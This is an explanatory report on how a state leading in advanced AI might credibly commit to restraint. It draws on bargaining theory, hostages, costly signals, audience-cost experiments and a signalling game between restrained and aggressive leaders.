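# How a Leading AI State Could Bind Itself: Pledges, Hostages, Locks and Other Costly Commitments

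## What it means for a leading state to bind itself

A state binds itself when it arranges in advance that breaking a promise would badly hurt it or be impossible. Ancient rulers did this by exchanging hostages, and modern governments do it with treaties, inspections and public pledges. The subject matters again because one state may get artificial intelligence (AI) systems far more capable than anyone else's, and with them a large and sudden gain in military and economic power. Other governments can see this coming, and some may take reckless risks in a race to catch up, while others may consider a preventive attack, made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. A state that wants to avoid both reactions has a reason to offer guarantees today about how it will behave once nobody can easily stop it.

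The leading state, or leader, is the one that others expect to have advanced AI well before they do. Most writers have the United States in mind, though the argument applies to any state in that position. A rival is a state that fears what the leader could then do and might act to prevent it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the extreme form of the fear, in which the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all others and keep doing so. Such a lead might come from new kinds of weapon, devastating cyberattacks or very skilful influence operations. It is doubtful that any AI could deliver it, especially against rivals that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, but a government may act on the fear long before anyone knows whether such a lead is possible. The government fears that the leader will use its advantage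 to threaten another state's survival or sovereignty, which Patell and Guest call "trampling".

As of February 2026, the United States was credited with several advantages in AI development. Several American companies were openly trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, and some actors in other countries wanted to do the same. AI systems already help researchers build the next generation, so a small early lead could compound into a very large one.

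This report discusses states, even though companies build the AI, because governments buy from those companies. The Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million. Rivals may also think the companies and the government are more closely connected than they are. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts read AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

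Patell and Guest argue that a leading state should give up some of its advantage out of self-interest. A war with a near-equal would be ruinous even for the winner, so a leader should bind itself whenever it values avoiding that war more than keeping the option of crushing its rivals. In a partial precedent from the Cold War, the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability over the ability to win a nuclear war. A leader could also decline to build the most powerful systems or deliberately keep the international balance even, and binding is for cases where it gains the lead anyway.

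### Why a sincere promise is not enough

In the standard analysis, promises between states can fail even when nobody is lying. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because war is destructive, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they fail to reach it is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it, and both sides know this now.

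Preventive war is the clearest case. A rising state would promise to go easy on a declining one once it is strong, and the declining state would accept if it could rely on the promise, but it can't. On Fearon's account, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime from a much stronger neighbour, even if it does not expect an invasion. Before 1914, Russia might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have pushed anyway, because Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fear of Russian growth made Berlin more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war by itself.

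In a numerical example of how bad the problem can get, two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period, forever. Both value a unit next period at 0.95 today, so the whole flow is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning the whole flow, but the war destroys a tenth of it. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 per period to the state about to decline, or 9 in total. Next period, power shifts completely to the leader. From then on, the leader could take everything without loss, and war would bring the other state nothing.

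What can the leader offer to prevent an attack today? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general formula. The most it can credibly offer is

1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]

where δ is the discount factor, B is the value of the whole flow, and M₁(t+1) is what the leader could secure by force next period. The 1 is this period's flow, all of which the leader can hand over at once. The rest is the future, and there the leader can credibly leave the other side only what it could not take by force. In this case B and M₁(t+1) are both 20, so the bracket is zero and the offer is 1. War is worth 9. The declining state attacks.

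Suppose the leader can make a binding promise. The flow from next period onward is worth 19 in today's terms, so a guaranteed share *s* must satisfy 1 + 19*s* ≥ 9. The smallest such share is 8/19, or about 0.42 per period. The leader would keep 11 for itself, compared with 9 from war now, so it gains from being bound. One period later, however, the danger has passed, and breaking the promise would give the leader the extra 0.42 every period, worth about 8.4 at that point. To keep its word, the leader must stand to lose more than 8.4, out of a total of 20, by breaking it.

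The numbers are invented, but the result does not require complete domination. If war would still destroy a tenth of the flow after the shift, attack becomes the better choice once the leader's chance of victory jumps from one half to anything above about 64 percent in a single period. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting (here, 2). Speed therefore matters as much as size, because the states can keep adjusting their settlement to a slow shift, which is why AI looks worse than ordinary economic growth.

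The more destructive a war would be, the less reason the declining state has to start one. If fighting today would destroy nine-tenths of the flow, it would be worth only 1 to the declining state, and the leader's offer of 1 would be just enough to prevent war. A rival that expects a preventive war to go nuclear may therefore put up with a lot before it attacks.

The model also assumes that both states have perfect knowledge. Real rivals would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader will get one, and whether it would want to exploit it. Patell and Guest find this hopeful, because a guarantee would then only have to keep the rival below the point at which it would choose war. Their logic seems right to me, but uncertainty can just as easily lead the rival to assume the worst.

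Fearon notes that if the sources of power can be transferred between states, a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength. This solution doesn't require trust. Classical diplomacy had a similar custom called compensation, in which a power that gained territory let its neighbours make matching gains, weakening their motive to attack it.

### Hostages

Inside a country, courts solve much of this. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that legal textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because it lets a firm make promises that others can rely on. A firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. States have no court above them that can force them to keep their promises, so they need a substitute.

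The oldest substitute is the hostage, something the promiser values that another party can seize or destroy if the promiser breaks its word. Schelling (1980) observes that the ancients exchanged hostages where trust was missing, and describes the nuclear "balance of terror" as a massive modern version of the same institution, with whole populations as the hostages. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applies the idea to commerce, where firms use hostages to support exchange. It distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from credible threats, which are one-sided attempts to pre-empt an advantage. The AI case fits the commercial pattern imperfectly because only one side is about to become overwhelmingly strong, so most of the hostages would have to come from that side.

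A hostage must also be worth more to the party that gives it than breaking the promise would be. The economist Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, uses the Norse story of the Fenris wolf, whom the gods want to tie up. They promise to free him if he cannot break the fetter, but no higher power can enforce the promise, so the wolf asks for a guarantee. In the myth, the god Tyr puts a hand in the wolf's mouth. The fetter holds, and the gods leave the wolf bound even though Tyr loses the hand, because the hand is worth less to them than a captive wolf.

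A third party can hold the hostage in escrow, under agreed conditions, but Schelling saw that a third party can be bought off. In his example, a house buyer strengthens his refusal to pay more than $16,000 by betting a third person $5,000 that he won't. The seller can then pay that person a modest sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, if a country held a leader's assets in escrow, the leader could bribe or threaten it into returning them after the shift.

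Schelling also writes that two countries may have to take the more drastic step of destroying an island's usefulness to keep it out of military use. This is a capability-removing commitment, which leaves the leader unable to break its word, at least for a time. Patell and Guest call it a foreclosure guarantee. With a hostage, which is an incentive-changing commitment, the leader can still break its word but would lose something by doing so.

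### Tied hands, sunk costs and two other signals

A commitment has to change what the leading state will do, and a rival has to believe it. Political scientists study the second problem through costly signals, which are acts that show a state's intentions because they cost something, now or later. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A government ties its hands when it arranges to incur a cost only if it breaks its word. His main example is the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing out of a public commitment. A government sinks costs when it incurs them at the start, whatever it does later, as when it mobilises troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats this as the difference between commitment and signalling, because tying hands changes the state's later choice while sinking costs only reveals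 something about the state.

That difference is a problem for a leading AI state. Sunk costs can distinguish sincere states from insincere ones only if sincere states are more willing to bear them. Patell and Guest argue that a state planning to exploit its lead would bear them just as willingly, to placate its rivals until it had gained that lead.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of cost to Fearon's two. It classifies costs by whether they fall at the start or later, and by whether they depend on the state's later conduct. Installment costs fall later regardless of conduct. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Reducible costs fall at the start, but the state can recover some of the money by following through. Bomb shelters, for example, are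 expensive in peacetime but reduce losses if the state carries out its threat to fight. A leader that promised restraint would instead recover its stake by leaving its rivals alone.

A 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, was an early attempt to apply the four signals to AI. It covered the everyday risk that governments misread each other's intentions about AI, not what would restrain a state with overwhelming power, so its examples are modest.

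| Signal | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Licensing rules for algorithms; large test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
| Tied-hands costs | Later | Yes, the state pays if it breaks its word | Public policy statements; votes in multilateral bodies |
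| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, the state recovers them if it keeps its word | More interpretable AI models; work on investment standards |

Quek tested all four types of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry it out. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, participants found a threat with a cost of 2 no more credible than one with a cost of 0. With sunk costs, for instance, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. With reducible costs, the average rose at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

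This is only mildly encouraging for escrow, in which a leader deposits something valuable and gets it back by behaving well. The respondents were members of the public judging a threat between imaginary countries, whereas a defence ministry judging a promise from a future superpower has more to lose by being wrong. The scale also stopped at "extremely costly", while in the worked case the penalty must exceed two-fifths of everything the leader could have.

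### Three tests

Each kind of commitment faces the same three questions.

To bind itself, a leading state must stand to lose more by breaking its word than it would gain from exploiting its lead, with both measured after the shift in power. Patell and Guest warn that if AI brings enormous economic growth, a deposit that looks huge today may later look trivial to the state that made it.

*Who can still impose that loss after the shift?* A penalty needs someone able to carry it out. Ordinary agreements often survive because each side wants the other's cooperation later. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but either could shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't prevent this, because a dead victim can't retaliate. A rival that the leader has disarmed is in much the same position, as is a foreign government that holds the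 leader's property but can no longer refuse its demands.

*How long would the leader need to undo the arrangement?* For a capability the leader gave up, this is the rebuild time. It should be compared with the response time, which is how long others need to notice a breach and act on it effectively. If the leader can rebuild in six months and its rivals need a year to respond, the sacrifice gives them almost no protection. If rebuilding takes three years, they have time to act while the leader is still vulnerable. A guarantee that eventually runs out may be enough for rivals who expect to catch up before then.

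## The view that no promise outlasts overwhelming power

Pessimists think that no promise can bind a state with a decisive strategic advantage, because a promise restrains a state only while someone can punish it for cheating, and nobody could punish a state that powerful. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. By superintelligence they mean AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that the United States would use such a system only for peaceful purposes.

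Hendrycks and Khoja's case for distrust starts with the pace of weapons development, which worries them more than any single weapon. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could keep fielding new breakthroughs before other countries had answered the last one. Countries can usually live with a military gap, but this one might let the leading state dominate them completely. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They say most projections put the time from there to superintelligence at months to years. A rival that waits until then to see how the leader behaves may be unable to respond.

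Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to rely on sabotage. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence scheme they defend, states threaten to disrupt any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and escalate if the project continues. They still see a place for agreements as long as other states can detect violations and stop them, which rules out promises that have to hold after rivals have lost the power to enforce them.

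They make the point about trust in only a few sentences, and Patell and Guest object that they never consider whether a state could build trust deliberately. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another reply to the sabotage view, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. This is attractive if assurance is possible, but the pessimists deny that it is.

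Delaney makes a fuller argument in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which says that countries mostly keep treaties because breaking them brings ostracism, worse trade and less military cooperation. A country with a decisive advantage can ignore these penalties, even for treaties it signed before it had the advantage. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks it more likely than not that a country that develops superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. Yet other countries would much prefer a bargain to risking a nuclear war, if the leader could guarantee that it would leave them alone and share its new wealth.

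Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had overwhelming power. The United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it thought were challenging its core interests, which makes its promises harder to trust. Even so, Delaney gives only about a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected near-total disempowerment, would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by six months. China might hold back because it feared escalation or expected to catch up.

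Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similarly bleak result by modelling the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated dealings often make cooperation easier, yet in Root's models they add to the instability, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Root sees more room for cooperation when the models include dangers to both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. But a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the players can't make binding promises, so these models can't show whether such promises are possible.

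### A game with two kinds of leader

Patell and Guest model promises by reversing Fearon's game about threats, in which a state tries to show that it will fight. In their version, the state tries to show that it will hold back.

The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival knows only the probability of each. The leader first sends a signal that carries a cost, m. The rival sees the signal and then attacks or waits. If it attacks, the game ends and each side loses c, the cost of war. If it waits, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

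Peace counts as zero for everyone. If the leader exploits its lead, an aggressive leader gains V, a restrained leader gains nothing, and the rival loses V_B. This is worse for the rival than war, so V_B is larger than its cost of war, c.

The four kinds of cost differ only in when the leader incurs m. These payoffs are for an aggressive leader, and those for a restrained leader are the same except that V is zero.

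| Kind of cost | Rival attacks | Rival waits, leader exploits its lead | Rival waits, leader holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −c − m | V − m | −m |
| Installment | −c | V − m | −m |
| Tied hands | −c | V − m | 0 |
| Reducible | −c − m | V − m | 0 |

A signal could help in two ways. If only restrained leaders were willing to send it, the rival would learn which kind of leader it faced. Or the signal could make exploitation so damaging to the leader that even an aggressive one would hold back, in which case the rival would not need to know which kind it faced.

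### Why an aggressive leader copies the signal

Suppose the signal is a sunk cost, war would cost each side 20, and an aggressive leader values domination at 40. The rival will attack any leader that doesn't send the signal. A restrained leader will spend up to 20 on the signal, because a signal that cost more would be worse than war. An aggressive leader will spend up to 60, because avoiding war saves it 20 and lets it dominate later, which it values at 40.

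No sacrifice can show the rival that a leader is restrained, because any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one. At a sacrifice of 30, only the aggressive leader would still be willing, so a large gesture of goodwill ought to worry the rival more than a modest one. Raising V to 1,000 widens the gap, since the aggressive leader would then sacrifice up to 1,020 while the restrained leader's limit would still be 20.

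Installment costs fail for the same reason. Suppose the leader promises to pay for inspections of its data centres for the next thirty years. It owes the money whether or not it exploits its lead, so the payments themselves give it no reason to hold back, and an aggressive leader will readily make the promise.

This result covers only the sunk cost, and Quek notes that real signals usually mix several kinds. If a leader spends billions dismantling something it would need for an attack, the spending proves nothing, but the loss of the capability might matter a great deal. Patell and Guest also suggest that voters could be angrier with a government that breaks its word after spending heavily on the promise. The sunk cost would then help a little, by raising a penalty that the leader faces only if it breaks the promise.

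Ordinary rising powers have the same incentive to pretend. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising state with hostile aims will often cooperate while it is weak, because revealing its aims could provoke opposition that stops its rise. In the early 2000s, China had not yet done much to challenge the American-led order. Some American observers recognized that they could learn little from this restraint, since a hostile China would have behaved the same way to avoid containment and keep its economy growing. In the late nineteenth century, Britain similarly could not tell whether a rising, protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was benefiting from one at Britain's expense.

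Yoder thinks this makes reassurance systematically harder than threatening. Growing power makes a state's threats more believable, because it will be more willing to fight once it is stronger, but makes its promises of restraint less believable, because fewer things will hold it back. A state that really means to fight may also lose nothing by threatening to, since it never suffers the penalty for backing down. Honest reassurance usually requires some sacrifice. A peaceful state that cuts its forces becomes more vulnerable to third countries, so it may offer only small cuts, which a hostile state can easily match.

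American uncertainty about China led to hedging but, as Yoder notes, not to preventive war. That is mildly reassuring, but China's rise took decades, and the pessimists are concerned about a much faster shift in power.

### When a penalty is large enough

Tied-hands and reducible costs can work better, because the leader incurs them only if it exploits its lead. An aggressive leader then gets V − m from exploiting its lead and zero from peace, so it holds back only if m is at least as large as V.

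Suppose the leader would lose 50 by breaking its word. If domination is worth 40 to it, exploiting its lead would leave it 10 worse off than peace, so it holds back. If domination is worth 1,000, exploiting its lead would leave it 950 better off, so it breaks its word. The government made the same promise with the same sincerity in both cases.

If the penalty is large enough, both kinds of leader send the signal. The rival can't tell from it which kind it faces, but it can wait anyway. This is why Patell and Guest prefer costs that depend on later conduct. But someone must still be able to collect them. If the leader can seize an escrow deposit after the shift in power, m is zero regardless of the contract's terms.

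Patell and Guest find one special case in which a tied-hands or reducible cost does reveal the leader's intentions. In this case, an aggressive leader bears a cost, r, if it leaves its lead unused, perhaps because the rival might later build equally powerful AI and erase that lead. If r is at least as large as the cost of war, an aggressive leader would rather fight now than win a lead it can't use. The penalty for breaking the promise must also be at least V + c, or the leader would do better to make the promise and break it.

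Suppose an aggressive leader values war at −20, domination at 40 and holding back at −30. If the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is 50, it can make the promise, break it later and end up at −10. That is better than war, so it makes the same promise a restrained leader would. If the penalty is 65, breaking the promise leaves it at −25 and keeping it leaves it at −30. War is now its best option, so it refuses to promise. A restrained leader still promises, because it loses nothing by keeping its word, and the rival can therefore tell the two apart.

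It's an odd kind of success, because the rival starts a war with the aggressive leader. A restrained leader benefits a lot, but only if its penalty is even larger than the one needed to make an aggressive leader hold back in the simpler game. Even here, sunk and installment costs don't separate the two kinds of leader, because an aggressive leader that has incurred them can still exploit its lead without further penalty and so never has to suffer r.

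### Shrinking penalties and changing intentions

Everything so far depends on comparing m with V. Patell and Guest give two reasons why a comparison that looks safe today may not stay safe.

One difficulty is called the power shift problem. The leader makes its promise while it still needs other countries, but has to keep it when it may no longer need them. V can grow, because more capable AI makes domination easier and more rewarding, and m can shrink. If a leader puts up a deposit equal to a tenth of its annual income and its economy then grows twentyfold, the deposit is worth half a percent of its new annual income. A bad reputation also hurts less if the leader no longer wants much from the countries that dislike it.

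Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures might add up to a credible commitment. In the game, ten penalties of 50 would add up to 500, which deters a leader that values domination at 400 but not one that values it at 1,000. The measures may also fail together. If each relies on foreign governments to punish the leader, a lead that frees it from one penalty probably frees it from the rest. A penalty that grew with the leader's economy would solve part of the problem, but only if someone could still enforce it.

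Their other worry is the type shift problem, in which a restrained leader becomes an aggressive one. Elections and coups replace governments, officials change their minds, and power itself may corrupt them. No official has ever held anything like a decisive strategic advantage, so a rival can infer little from their good behaviour in ordinary office about what they would do with one. Yoder cites Fearon's related view that tying hands works less well over long periods because the commitment binds later leaders less firmly than the one who made it.

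Patell and Guest give this problem a formula. Let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its lead. If the rival waits, its expected loss is p × V_B. If it attacks, it loses c. So it waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B

If the rival would lose 20 units of value in a war and 100 under domination, it can accept up to a 20 percent chance of domination rather than fight. If it would lose 1,000 under domination, the limit falls to 2 percent. A government that thinks its survival is at stake would have to be extremely confident about the leader's future politics to accept that risk.

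The formula is correct if an aggressive leader would exploit its lead, but Patell and Guest apply it to the tied-hands case, where the penalty is large enough to deter such a leader. A restrained leader that turned aggressive would still face a penalty of 50 for a prize of 40, so exploiting its lead would leave it 10 worse off. The rival could therefore safely wait even if the leader were certain to turn aggressive.

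The result holds only if V has outgrown m by the time the lead arrives. This can happen through the power shift problem, in which the prize grows or the penalty shrinks. It can also happen if the new leader wants domination more than anyone allowed for when they set the penalty. Patell and Guest describe a leader's type as the degree to which it sees gains in exploiting its lead, so a change of government might raise V from 40 to 1,000 without any change in technology. In either case, the rival has to judge whether the penalty will still exceed the prize as the most aggressive government likely to be in power would value them.

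The special case with r is an exception. There, a penalty can be large enough to show what a government wants today but too small to restrain the same government later. With a penalty of 65, the aggressive leader refused to make the promise and the restrained one made it. Suppose the restrained leader later turns aggressive and starts to worry about wasting its lead. It can no longer choose war, because the rival has already waited. Exploiting the lead gives it −25 and leaving it unused gives it −30, so it exploits the lead, even though the penalty is well above the prize of 40. To restrain it, the penalty would have to be at least V + r, which here is 70.

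### What the game leaves out

Patell and Guest give the rival only two choices, to attack or to wait. Real states have many milder options, such as sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks and arming themselves. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, modelled a declining state that responds with limited containment, and found that this reduces a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation. This is probably because good behaviour no longer gives the rising state complete freedom to grow, so it gains less by pretending.

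*Putting Yourself Out There*, by Schram and Yoder, models a rising state that chooses how hard to push against a declining one, a choice that affects how far power shifts. The declining state can do nothing, fight a full war or choose something in between, which they call "hassling". They find that the option of hassling prevents war and lets a rising state credibly show its aims by holding back. This contradicts the common argument that declining states will often attack harmless rising ones by mistake.

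It is a good reply to the claim that reassurance is hopeless during a shift in power. An AI leader could show its aims by slowing a threatening project while its rivals can still interfere with it. But rivals would learn only about the government that slowed the project, and a later government could speed it up again. The signal also works only while rivals can still interfere, so if power jumps suddenly, there may be no time to send it.

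V may also be smaller than the pessimists assume. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that even with decisive new weapons, a state would face important limits in turning military power into political results. Delaney similarly distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which the leader would almost certainly win, from an overwhelming one, with which it would win at almost no cost. A leader with only a decisive advantage might have to divert resources from its own explosive growth to subdue China, and give up the gains from trade. If such costs cut V from 1,000 to 40, a penalty of 50 would again be enough.

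Delaney also sees why a leader might go ahead anyway. China could not challenge the leader in the short term but might catch up later, so the leader might want to weaken China before then. Patell and Guest call this worry r, and it adds to the temptation. With V at 40 and r at 30, the total is 70, so a penalty of 50 is too small to deter the leader.

The last omission is the value of peace itself, which Patell and Guest set at zero for both kinds of leader, so a restrained leader in their game wants peace only to avoid the cost of war. Outside the game, they acknowledge that a state might prefer outgrowing its rivals peacefully to ruling over them as a tyrant. If a restrained leader values a peaceful order in itself at 60, while war still costs 20 and an aggressive leader still values domination at 40, the restrained leader will sink up to 80 to be left alone and the aggressive leader only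 up to 60. Only the restrained leader would then accept a sunk cost of 70, so rivals could tell the two apart.

So the finding that sunk costs reveal nothing depends on that zero. It fails whenever a restrained leader wants peace more than an aggressive leader wants domination, which is plausible when V is 40 but much less so when it is 1,000. Even when a sunk cost does reveal restraint, the 70 is gone once the leader has paid it, so a later government that cared less about peace could exploit the lead without losing anything more.

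## The view that public pledges and reputation bind

A government gives up almost nothing by making a public pledge, but it may suffer for breaking one. Its voters and legislators can turn against it, and foreign governments can stop believing what it says. If those reactions are strong enough, the pledge binds the government. Patell and Guest give the example of an American vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. The vow has to be public because voters and foreign governments can't punish a government for breaking a promise they don't know about.

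The theory was first developed to explain threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each government decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A government that backs down suffers a domestic penalty, called an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A bluffing government therefore has more to lose the longer it holds out, and each side can infer how much the other cares from how long it persists. Once the crisis has begun, visible military strength has no direct effect on who gives way. The government that would suffer more at home for backing down is less likely to do so, and Fearon expected democracies to suffer more.

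Fearon also thought that democracies might signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states, and so have less reason to fear each other. If the same mechanism worked for promises of restraint, it would help a democracy that led in AI. But the rival most likely to fear American AI is China, which is not a democracy.

Moon and Souva (2016) argue in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* that audience costs can help when governments are unsure of each other's intentions, but that theory gives no reason to expect them to help with commitment problems. A leading AI state faces both problems, and audience costs could solve the second only if they outweighed what the state would gain from domination.

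### How much voters punish a broken promise

History is a poor guide to how heavily the public punishes leaders for empty threats, because governments that expect heavy punishment avoid making threats they might abandon. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, therefore used survey experiments. Americans read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing, and others read that the president stayed out from the start. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president had made the empty threat, and 72 percent of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. Tomz found that empty threats reduced approval across a wide range of conditions.

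Tomz's president failed to act, but a state breaks a pledge of restraint by acting. In 1861, Abraham Lincoln promised not to invade the South and within four months approved an attack on its forces at Manassas. In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this kind of reversal on 2,226 Americans in the summer of 2014, using nearly the same story as Tomz. In some versions, the president cited new information to explain the reversal.

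| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval if the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| The US will send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US will send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 12 points for breaking the promise to stay out, compared with 22 for the empty threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may hear "stay out" as "stay out for now", or assume that a president who changes course has learned something. When the president cited new information, the penalty for breaking the promise fell to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

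A leading AI state that wanted to exploit its lead would have an obvious excuse for breaking its pledge. Its government could say that secret intelligence showed a rival preparing an attack, and most voters could not check.

Even the 12 points may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and again found a penalty for empty threats, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. Quek used a similar design and did find a penalty for violating a commitment to peace. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of penalty that would bind a state to a pledge of restraint.

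If people punish broken promises to protect their country's reputation, they might stop once the country no longer needs anyone's trust. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a blog post about survey experiments, reports that Americans also disapprove of foreign leaders who back down from threats. America's reputation is not at stake in those cases, so they may simply dislike inconsistency, and that dislike could outlast the shift in power. Party loyalty may not cancel it either. *Is There a Trump Effect* describes an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for empty threats. Both findings concern threats, however, and nobody knows how far they apply to promises of restraint.

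### If the leader is a one-party state

China could be the state that pulls ahead, and Fearon's argument suggests that its leaders' pledges would be less credible because they don't face competitive national elections. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026), Takei, Moon and Imada tested whether people in a rival country see it that way. In October 2025, they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that another country threatened to remove an American military base from its neighbour's territory by force, and then did nothing. The Americans guessed how that country's own people would judge their leader.

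Respondents expected the empty threat to cut the leader's approval by 27 points in a democracy and 30 in a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also found threats from the two about equally credible. These results fit an argument by Weeks (2008) that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as high as those in democracies. Takei and colleagues cite this argument, along with experiments in China and Russia that suggest such costs exist there.

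Disapproval creates an audience cost only if someone can act on it. In a one-party state such as China, that would mostly be other senior party members. If they can remove a leader who embarrasses the country, breaking a pledge might carry a real penalty. If the leader has filled the top posts with loyal followers, it probably wouldn't. Foreign governments may struggle to tell which is the case.

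Outsiders can misjudge democracies too. Takei and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics during the Cuban Missile Crisis. An audience cost that a rival ignores might still restrain the leader, but it won't reassure the rival.

### What a reputation for restraint is worth

Foreign governments can also punish a broken promise by refusing to believe the next one. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that powerful states need a good reputation most. Like Yoder, they think that power strengthens a state's threats but weakens its assurances, so a powerful state needs a record of leaving countries alone when they comply.

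They tested this by asking Americans how they would respond to Chinese demands in an imagined dispute, while varying China's power and its record of restraint. More power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible. A bad record lowered the credibility of its assurances by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They found no clear sign that the value of a good record depended on China's power, which is mildly encouraging. But the respondents were imagining a stronger China, which would still be far less powerful than a state that nobody can resist.

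Governments seem to draw lessons from past conduct. When American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao Zedong decided that the United States was aggressive and dismissed its later promises of restraint. Libya is closer to the AI case, because the United States made its promise in return for Libya giving up a means of defence. In 2003, Muammar al-Gadhafi sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, and then dismantled Libya's early nuclear programme. The United States intervened against his government in 2011. Cebul and colleagues say only that it "arguably" reneged, but a government deciding whether to trust an American pledge about AI would probably judge the intervention more harshly.

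A Brown University summary of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* describes the same tension in efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The more credible the threat of punishment, the less credible the assurance that a country could avoid it by obeying. This suggests that a leading AI state that backs its AI policy with threats will find it harder to reassure others.

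Patell and Guest cite another experiment as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive future military buildup by either China or Japan. Some also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Reading this lowered their belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and in Japan's by only 0.16. Their willingness to work with either government did not clearly change.

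If other countries react in the same way, a broken pledge would do the least damage among the leader's allies, whose cooperation the leader probably needs most. Rivals would react more strongly, but they already distrusted the leader. A government can also stop believing another government's promises and still trade with it.

### Why governments leave themselves a way out

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that when states promise to go to war, they almost never expose themselves to a real penalty for breaking the promise. Governments fear that a binding promise will drag them into the wrong war, so they give up some credibility to keep their freedom of choice.

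Alliance treaties are Reiter's best evidence. Every one since 1945 includes flexible language that lets a member stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. Reiter finds no clear violations of these treaties, but this record is less impressive than it sounds because they are so easy to obey. President Lyndon Johnson was unusual in believing, in 1964, that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. Other presidents used the same treaty's flexibility to stay out of several conflicts.

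Clear cases of audience costs at work are also rare in crises since 1945. Leaders avoid threats that would leave them no way out, and voters tend to care more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent.

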